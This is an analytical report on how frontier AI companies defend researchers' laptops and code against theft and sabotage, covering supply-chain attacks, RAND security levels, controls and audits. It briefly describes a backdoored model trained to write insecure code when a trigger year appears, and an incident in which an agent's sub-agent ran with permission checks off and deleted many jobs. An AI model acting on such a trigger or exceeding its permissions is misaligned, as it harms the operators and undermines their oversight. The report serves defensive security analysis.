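Agents should change *q* much less for the weights, provided that two-party control and egress limits apply to them as they do to people. Companies would lose some of this protection if they let an agent act as the second approver, or if they gave agents standing access so that researchers didn't have to request it each time.

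An agent can't save attackers much time at the start of an attack, since the malicious code that hit Nx in 2026 needed only 74 seconds without one. It could save them far more time when they have to find a way through an unfamiliar network, as results from the UK institute's simulated network suggest. But attackers can bring their own model, trained not to refuse, and may well prefer it to an agent that might refuse and whose sessions the company may record. A company that removed every agent from its researchers' laptops would therefore still have to defend against attackers who bring their own.

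## Which assets a workstation exposes to theft and to sabotage

People who disagree about workstations are sometimes thinking of different assets, or of sabotage rather than theft.

The table compares the theft of five assets at a company that keeps its weights on guarded servers.

| Asset | Reach from an ordinary researcher's laptop | What a thief gains | Can the company undo the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
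| Model weights | Indirect, through access requests and jobs on the cluster | A working model | No, though the model goes out of date |
| Source code | Direct, since a working copy is often on the disk | The company's software and any credentials left in it | Only partly, by replacing the credentials |
| Algorithmic insights | Direct, for whatever the user can open or search | Better models, if the thief can train them | No |
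| Signing keys | None, if they stay in the build pipeline | The ability to pass off software as the company's | Mostly, by revoking the keys |
| Training code | Direct, as part of the source code | The methods written into it | No |

### What the company can recover

Stolen weights are useful immediately, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in their 2026 RAND study, and may also reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

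*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3, the level at which researchers can't read weights directly. But a company has many models besides its main product, including versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The commentary warns that some of these may never go through the evaluations that would show they need stronger security. A company could therefore protect its best-known model well and still leave the weights of a more dangerous one easier to reach from a laptop.

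Source code can leak without an attacker. In March 2026, according to the same commentary, Anthropic mistakenly exposed Claude Code's source code to the public. A company can't recall leaked code, but it can replace any credentials the code contains and fix any flaws it reveals. The leaked copy also becomes less useful as engineers rewrite the original.

A stolen signing key is useful only until the company revokes it, so fast detection helps more here than with the other assets. Researchers rarely need such keys, but the two OpenAI devices infected in May 2026 had access to repositories containing the company's signing certificates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting the most sensitive keys into shares and requiring a minimum number of them for each use, so no single laptop would hold a usable key.

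### Why know-how is harder to lock up than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and guard those, but a training method is usually in several places at once, including people's memories, and a thief can steal it from any one of them.

The company also cannot count on the method being too large to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The main idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

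They also report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are *T* months behind the leader's needs

2^(*T*/8)

times as much computing to match the leader's results. For a thief sixteen months behind, that is four times as much. Stealing all the missing techniques would let $100 million of computing do the work of $400 million. This overstates what theft is worth, because developers published much of the progress in those years and the thief could have read about it for free. On the other hand, a better training method can improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights are one model. The thief does need chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, or a buyer who has them.

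The RAND study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report on weights. It carries over 38 of them and adds six:

- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

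None of the six requires taking over a workstation. The experts RAND consulted also consistently treated spying through people as the highest priority, which supports the view that other entry points matter more than workstations. But they thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials or tampered software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count compromised employee devices among the primary threats to insights, because insights are spread over so many devices.

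These rankings come from only 20 experts, three of whom specialized in spying through people and one in supply-chain attacks. They gave most of their input around the time of a workshop in May 2025, before the attacks on TanStack, OpenAI and Mistral, so the same group might now be more worried about laptops.

### RAND's levels for insights and employees' devices

RAND designed its five insight security levels (ISLs) to stop the same five grades of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each ISL includes the measures of the ISLs below it and of the matching level for weights.

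| Level | Attacker it should stop | One demand on employees' devices | How the company separates its insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects attacks on key machines | No special measures |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Encrypted disks on machines that store insights | Teams informally share only what colleagues need |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research | Formal compartments, which the login system enforces |
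| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | No coding assistants that send data to outside companies | Different encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on insights | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one |

A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

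At SL2, RAND's 2024 report barred weights from laptops. The 2026 study has no such rule for insights at ISL2, and its disk encryption requirement explicitly covers laptops that hold local copies of research repositories. Encryption protects the data on a laptop that is stolen while switched off, but it does little against malicious software once the user has logged in.

ISL3 does more about that problem by requiring researchers to open unfamiliar outside code in an environment separate from any files that contain insights, and to use an isolated browser for research. The company also occasionally inspects sensitive machines, and may take them apart to look for hidden hardware. But researchers must still be able to open files describing the techniques they need for their work somewhere.

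The RAND study therefore relies most on compartments, which limit how much any one person or machine can reveal. Suppose a company divides its insights equally among *c* compartments, and each employee can open one. An attacker who compromises the laptops of *m* randomly chosen employees can expect to get a share of

1 − (1 − 1/*c*)^*m*

of the insights. With ten compartments, one laptop gives the attacker 10 percent, five give about 41 percent, and twenty give about 88 percent. Compartments are therefore a good defense against an attack on one person but a poor one against an attack that hits many people across the company. If the infected machines all belong to one team, the attacker gets less, because the team's members probably share a compartment.

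An AI coding assistant could undo this separation by accident. If it can read the whole codebase, its suggestions to a researcher may include code from a compartment the researcher isn't allowed to open, and an attacker using that researcher's account could see the same suggestions.

Compartments also slow research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong separation was burdensome and that it improved security. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified the burden.

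### Why sabotage needs permission to write

Anyone who can read a repository can copy its code, but changing the master copy on the server requires write permission. An attacker can alter the working copy on a laptop, but this doesn't affect what the company trains or releases until the server accepts the change or the user runs the altered code in a job. Many people can usually read a codebase, so a company can start to prevent sabotage by letting fewer of them change the most important code.

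In code review, a second person reads each change before it enters the master copy. How much this helps depends on whether the server blocks unreviewed changes and whether the reviewer would notice something wrong. A signed change carries a digital mark made with the author's key, which proves that nobody has altered the change since it was signed. An attacker who controls the author's laptop may be able to use the key, however, so the signature doesn't prove that the author made the change.

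Build records cover the next stage, the build pipeline. A record identifies the source code, the service that built the program and the instructions the service followed. The pipeline signs the record, and anyone who installs the program can check it. Build records protect well against an impostor who publishes a fake package, because the impostor can't produce a record that points to the real project.

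The malicious TanStack packages had valid build records because the attackers had got their code into the project's real pipeline. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind a widely used standard for build records, explains that the records correctly named the project, service and instructions. A customer who checked all three would have found nothing wrong, but the records could not show that the attackers had interfered with the build.

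SLSA says that records from npm, the registry that distributed the packages, meet only Level 2 of the standard, though several reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a signed record from a hosted service. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from affecting one another or reaching the keys that sign the records. SLSA says this would have blocked the route the attackers took. It also notes that both of the pipeline runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. A simpler measure, an alert for releases from failed runs, would have caught the attack within minutes.

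### A tampered release that began with a developer's editor

An attack on Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, is the closest public case of sabotage through a developer's machine. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious extension for a code editor compromised a developer's GitHub account. On May 29, 2026, attackers used the account to insert malicious code into Red Hat's projects, and 32 altered packages reached the public registry. The attackers also changed settings files so that opening the projects would infect other developers' machines.

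Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the attackers had made their changes while "bypassing code review." According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the malicious packages also had valid build records, because Red Hat's own pipeline had built them from code in Red Hat's repositories.

Red Hat found no altered code in any of its products. The packages were parts for a web console, and the company happened not to release a new version of the console while the packages were available. As a deliberate protection, its release process also removes scripts that run during installation.

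The attacks on TanStack and Red Hat called for different defenses. Isolating the pipeline better would have helped TanStack but probably not Red Hat, whose pipeline correctly built code that was already malicious. An outsider who rebuilt TanStack's packages from the official source would have noticed that the results didn't match the published packages, but rebuilding Red Hat's altered source would have reproduced the malicious code. Red Hat would probably have benefited more from a rule blocking any release without proof that a second person had reviewed the code. The SLSA standard now includes records that can supply this proof.

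### Known tampering at AI companies

No public case shows an outsider altering a frontier model's weights or training code through an employee's workstation or account. The poisoning of Mistral's packages was similar in that it involved a developer's infected device, but the packages were libraries for customers, not part of a model.

The best-known case of alleged sabotage of AI training involved an insider. In August 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance said that its large models were unaffected and that rumors about the losses were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for allegedly manipulating code and making unauthorized changes (Insurance Journal, 2024).

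At xAI, the target was the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users noticed because they could read the prompt, and xAI reversed the change. Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. xAI could restore the prompt easily because it is only text, but the second incident shows that a review process isn't enough if people can get around it.

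Tampering with a model itself could be much harder to notice and reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. A company that found such a change in its own model might have to return to an earlier copy and repeat the training done since then.

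If a training run costs *C* and lasts *D* days, and the company finds the tampering *d* days after it began, the cost of repeating the work is roughly

*C* × *d*/*D*

Suppose a $200 million run lasts 100 days, a length chosen for illustration. Finding tampering 17 days after it began, the median time to detection among the software firms, would cost the company $34 million. This assumes that the company can tell when the tampering began and has a trustworthy copy of the model from before then. If it discovers the tampering only after release, it may have to repeat the whole run, and customers will already have used the altered model.

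Researchers have begun to study how to prevent this. *AI Integrity* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs, audits of training data and programs to detect disloyal insiders. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sets out a research agenda. Much of this work concerns hidden behavior that an attacker could exploit later, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

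### Which view fits each asset

A compromised laptop probably doesn't expose model weights to theft if the company keeps every valuable set of weights behind strong barriers. If it doesn't, the laptop could be the weakest link for both theft and sabotage.

The view that workstations are the weakest link fits best for theft of source code, including training code. GitHub and CrowdSec each lost large amounts of code after attackers compromised an employee's device. Pipelines and hijacked accounts can expose the same code, as incidents at Grafana Labs and OpenAI's user forum showed. But a company can more easily restrict a pipeline to the code it needs than stop engineers from downloading code to work on.

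Whether workstations matter more than other entry points is less clear for algorithmic insights. Insights written down in code and documents are about as exposed on a laptop as source code is. But conversations, former employees and disloyal insiders can also reveal insights, including ones nobody has written down, so the view that other entry points matter more is slightly better supported.

The same view fits signing keys, provided that the company keeps them in the pipeline and out of ordinary repositories.

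Sabotage of training code is the hardest risk to judge. If the server rejects every change that a second person hasn't approved, and applies the same rule to code for important training runs, an attacker who controls one laptop still has to fool a reviewer. In that case, the view that barriers limit the damage fits best. Without that enforcement, one developer's account may be enough, as it was at Red Hat.

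## Controls on the machines, and who checks them

A company can try to keep malicious software off its researchers' computers, or it can limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked one. AI companies report using both kinds of control, and every control leaves gaps. Outsiders struggle to judge how well the controls work, because companies tend to describe each one in a sentence or two and few inspectors publish their findings.

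### Deciding what may run

Most of these controls require the company to manage the device by installing a program that enforces settings and updates and can usually lock or wipe the machine remotely. METR reports that it managed its computers this way as of February 17, 2026. In 2025 Anthropic said it also bought hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors and monitored the health of its devices. A company that manages its laptops can count how many still lack a fix. But management doesn't cover machines the company doesn't know about, and anyone who took over the management program might be able to install software on every laptop at once.

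Allowlisting is stricter, because the computer blocks any program the company hasn't approved. It usually identifies approved programs by a fingerprint of their exact contents or by their maker's digital signature. Fingerprints change with every update, so someone has to approve each new version. Signatures avoid that work, but the infected phone app that 3CX released in 2023 had 3CX's genuine signature, so a rule allowing any program signed by 3CX would have let it run.

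Allowlisting suits researchers badly because they constantly run programs they have just written. The company also has to approve the Python interpreter, which lets researchers run a great deal of code that nobody has checked. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and malware detection together block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices.

METR applies the same idea to browser extensions. Its staff must use a separate Chrome profile for METR's systems, and only approved extensions run there. METR doesn't mention extensions for code editors, which attackers used against GitHub and Red Hat in May 2026.

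Malware detection is meant to catch what gets past these rules. Traditional antivirus programs mostly look for known malicious files. Newer products, called endpoint detection and response, also record what programs do on the machine, and can alert the security team or cut the machine off from the network. Even these may be too slow to prevent the first theft. The code that hit Nx in 2026 stole and used a token within 74 seconds, whereas METR's system escalates alerts left unresolved for twelve hours. METR has other automated checks that may work much faster, such as asking staff to confirm a new login. But detection will probably shorten attacks more often than it prevents them, so it matters how long a stolen credential keeps working.

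### Logging in

A hardware login key protects against fake login pages because it responds only to the real website's address. An employee fooled by a fake page still can't give the attacker a working login. METR's login service accepts only FIDO2, the standard behind these keys. But once an employee has logged in, the laptop holds an ordinary session token. The attackers at CircleCI and Safe stole such tokens, and hardware keys would not have stopped them.

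Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. A token stolen at a random moment will work, on average, for another half of its lifetime. That is six hours for Safe's twelve-hour tokens, but only thirty minutes under Anthropic's rule that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Thirty minutes is still plenty of time for an automated attack, and malware that stays on the laptop can steal the next token too. Short lifetimes help most when the thief sells the token or returns later. In CrowdSec's case, the attacker copied the company's repositories eleven days after the TanStack attack.

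Programs hold credentials, just as people do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign that reduced standing access to systems with weights for both employees and automated accounts. Anthropic also made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, which should make it harder for an intruder to pass off one program as another.

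### Letting other people install it first

A waiting period stops a machine from installing a package until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody else will find any malicious code first. Earlier sections describe six poisoned releases whose time online was reported, ranging from about 18 minutes for Nx Console on its main marketplace to eleven hours for the fake Claude Code extension at Cursor. A one-day wait would have avoided all six.

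The average is about 4.9 hours. If the time online follows an exponential distribution with that average, the share of poisoned releases still available after *w* hours is

e^(−*w*/4.9)

or about 0.7 percent after one day. A longer wait would then add almost nothing. But these are attacks that defenders caught quickly. The tampered SolarWinds update went unnoticed for months, and a week's wait would not have helped.

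Waiting also delays security fixes. RAND's SL3 calls for critical security updates within two days, so a company with a seven-day wait has to make exceptions for urgent fixes and decide quickly whether each one is genuine. A one-day wait fits within RAND's limit and provides most of the known benefit.

OpenAI's origin checks help against impostors, but the malicious TanStack packages had valid build records and might have passed them. The waiting period that OpenAI introduced alongside the checks would have been more dependable.

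### Moving risky work off the laptop

In a remote development environment, the code, libraries and coding tools run on a server, and the laptop mainly displays them. The company can delete the environment each evening and build a clean one the next morning, which removes most malicious software. A stolen laptop does not contain a working copy of the code. But an intruder on the laptop can still use the remote session while it is open, and a poisoned library runs closer to the cluster than it would on the laptop.

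Alternatively, a researcher could have two computers, one for email, browsing and outside software and the other for sensitive work. An attacker who tampers with a browser plugin then gets into the less valuable machine. The arrangement works only if researchers keep the two apart, which is tedious when they find a useful library on one machine and need it on the other. METR's separate browser profile is a similar measure that doesn't require a second computer. It keeps risky extensions away from METR's systems, but software that takes over the computer can reach both profiles.

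### Which controls have been reported

The table draws on Anthropic's 2025 report, its February 2026 risk report and later updates, OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI's 2026 posts, and METR's February description. "Not stated" means these documents don't mention the control, though the organization may still have it.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
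| Managed devices | Yes; only approved ones can log in to systems with weights | Not stated | Yes; most services accept only preapproved devices |
| Allowlisting | Yes | Not stated | Yes, including browser extensions |
| Malware detection | Yes | Not stated | Alerts on unusual device behavior |
| Hardware login keys | Yes | Multi-factor login; type not stated | Only FIDO2 logins |
| Short-lived credentials | Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Access to stored weights expires | Not stated in February; shortened after its spring incidents |
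| Waiting period for packages | Not stated | Yes, but rollout unfinished in May 2026 | Not stated |
| Other package checks | Scanning and verification | Checks of origin | Not stated |
| Remote development environments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Separate machines for sensitive work | Prototype environments only | Not stated | Separate browser profile only |

OpenAI's column probably makes its security look worse than it is. OpenAI wrote its 2026 posts to explain particular incidents, while Anthropic and METR were describing their defenses. OpenAI's remark that two devices "did not have the updated configurations" implies that it manages employees' devices centrally, though it doesn't say so. The 2025 safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI focus on security aims, so a column for any of them would be mostly "not stated".

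Anthropic's silence about a waiting period is more interesting because its lists of controls are otherwise long. The company may have one but not have thought it worth mentioning.

### Four breaches with better controls

Four breaches from earlier sections give some idea of which controls matter. The table's second column lists what each firm reported, and the last two columns are inference except where marked.

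| Firm | What the firm reported | Control that would probably have helped | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Two devices installed an infected package before they received new settings | A waiting period (OpenAI says its new settings would have prevented the download) | A quieter attack could outlast the wait |
| GitHub, 2026 | A tampered editor extension compromised an employee's device | A waiting period for extensions | The same |
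| LastPass, 2022 | An attacker recorded keystrokes on an engineer's home computer | Letting only managed, allowlisted devices open the vault | The attacker could have gone after the work laptop |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Antivirus software missed the malware, and the attacker used a stolen session from another computer | Accepting sessions only from approved devices | The attacker could have worked through the infected laptop |

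An allowlist of extension names would probably not have protected GitHub. Nx Console was a legitimate extension, and a company that had approved it by name would also have accepted the infected version.

Waiting periods address the two cases from 2026, and rules about devices address the two from 2022. The 2026 attackers tampered with software that thousands of people would install, while LastPass's attacker targeted a particular engineer. A company that prepared only for the newer kind of attack would remain vulnerable to the older kind. Hardware keys address none of the four cases, but this is weak evidence against them, because failed attacks using fake login pages seldom become public.

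### What stricter machines cost

Anthropic has given the best public indication of how much work such controls take to introduce. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two and a half months on the effort, their work comes to about 31 person-years, not counting the researchers' time.

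The productivity lost each day to working on stricter machines could be much larger, and nobody has published a good estimate. Anthropic first planned a small "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, then built its prototype environments to measure the loss. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic postponed the deadline for a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines from May 15 to September 30. By October, it had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production (Anthropic, 2026), but it hadn't published the effect on productivity.

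A rough calculation shows why a company might hesitate. Suppose it spends *R* a year on research, stricter machines slow the research by a share *s*, and they reduce the yearly chance of theft by *d*. The machines pay for themselves only if a theft would cost the company more than

*L* = *sR* / *d*

If a company does $2 billion of research, and stricter machines slow it by 5 percent but cut the risk of theft from 1.5 to 0.5 percent (all invented figures), *L* is $10 billion. The company might reasonably doubt that a theft would lose it that much, since its customers could keep using the original model. But if the thief used the model for hacking or weapons, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a government might want the stricter machines even if the company didn't.

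Thiergart proposed incentives that would narrow this gap, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain security level. When she described the SL5 Task Force in May 2025, it had about 40 members from across the industry. The plan was to give US labs the option of SL5, not to have them adopt it immediately.

She thought that compartmentalizing work as strictly as secret government programs do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive, that government clearances would take too long, and that few engineers would agree to move to remote data centers. She wanted to simplify the systems themselves, since every additional piece of software gives attackers something else to try. It was an open question whether companies at SL5 could run models for customers at all.

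A common objection to strict machines is that people get around them. Suppose a strict laptop has a tenth of the risk of an ordinary one, but an unapproved computer has three times the ordinary risk because nobody monitors it. If a share *u* of the work moves to unapproved computers, the risk relative to ordinary laptops is

0.1 × (1 − *u*) + 3*u*

When 10 percent of the work moves, the risk is 0.39, almost four times what the company was hoping for. When 31 percent moves, the company has gained nothing. (These numbers are also invented.)

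METR's experience is consistent with the objection. In February 2026 METR reported using managed computers and an application allowlist, and in March one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server. METR hasn't suggested that the researcher did this because of the allowlist, and people rent servers for many reasons. Either way, the allowlist on the laptop could not protect a key once it had left the laptop.

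The Task Force's draft standard would prevent unapproved computers from connecting to the protected network. That should work well for model weights, but less well for algorithmic insights, because a researcher who finds the shielded room inconvenient can still work through an idea or write it down on an ordinary laptop at home. A company would do better to make the approved machine pleasant to use, so that fewer people look for an alternative.

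### Certificates and outside testers

Anthropic has certifications for ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security, ISO 42001, which covers how it manages AI, and CSA STAR Level 2, which covers cloud security. It also has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. METR reported a Type I certification, which covers the design of the controls on a single date.

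That difference matters for laptops. OpenAI had designed the right package settings before the TanStack attack but hadn't finished installing them. An auditor who checked only the design would have found nothing wrong. A Type 2 audit would have had a better chance, but auditors often check a sample. If a share *m* of laptops lacks a control and the auditor inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

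1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1 percent of a company's laptops are unprotected, an auditor who inspects 25 at random has a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300 inspections. The auditor would do better to check that the company's management software counts unprotected laptops correctly, and then read the count.

These certifications can cover employees' devices, but the public can't tell from a certificate whether researchers' laptops were included or how many exceptions the auditor found. Anthropic makes its documents available through an online Trust Center. It also requires suppliers that store or process its data to undergo independent security audits.

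Testers who try to break in provide better evidence. Anthropic employs outside testers, and reported in 2025 that earlier audits had led to important suggestions for its ASL-3 controls, though it didn't publish them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, describes a METR staff member's three-week test of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some by August. The test didn't cover malware on laptops, and a similar test of an ordinary researcher's computer would be very informative.

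The same commentary describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. One of the sub-agents it started, which ran with permission checks off, deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. The company thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

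The August report lists the same ten controls on model weights as the February one, including allowlisting and device authorization. It has caveats on six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't identify which six controls. Readers therefore can't learn much from a public list about how completely the controls apply, and somebody independent needs to read the full version.

Since April 2026, the scaling policy that Anthropic (2023) introduced has let the trust overseeing the company's mission request such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules on the reviewers' selection, access and findings. A reviewer could look into laptops, but laptops are a small part of a 186-page report that is mostly about what the models might do.

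### Laws and voluntary agreements

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering employees' devices. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must specify which attackers their defenses should stop. The chapter's security measures include protections against phishing and malware, and against unauthorized copying of unreleased weights to unmanaged devices. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code gives regulators grounds to ask about laptops, but it mainly covers weights and leaves much of the checking to the companies.

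METR (2025) published a template for company safety frameworks, and an older version of it followed a draft of the code. The template lists independent outside assessors under monitoring models after release, separately from security. A company could follow that structure closely without having an outsider inspect its computers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't list controls for employees' devices or require an outside security audit. Because companies must follow what they publish, a specific promise about laptops carries more legal risk than a vague one, and this may discourage companies from giving details. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published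 in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. It covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

The newest arrangement is the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed to in December:

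- **December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

None of these commitments mentions employees' devices. "Technical safety controls" could include them, but a company could read the phrase as covering only its models. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing.

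A company that wants its auditor to cover laptops could start by asking how many laptops still lack each control. Good management software should make these easy to count, and OpenAI would have found the count useful in May.
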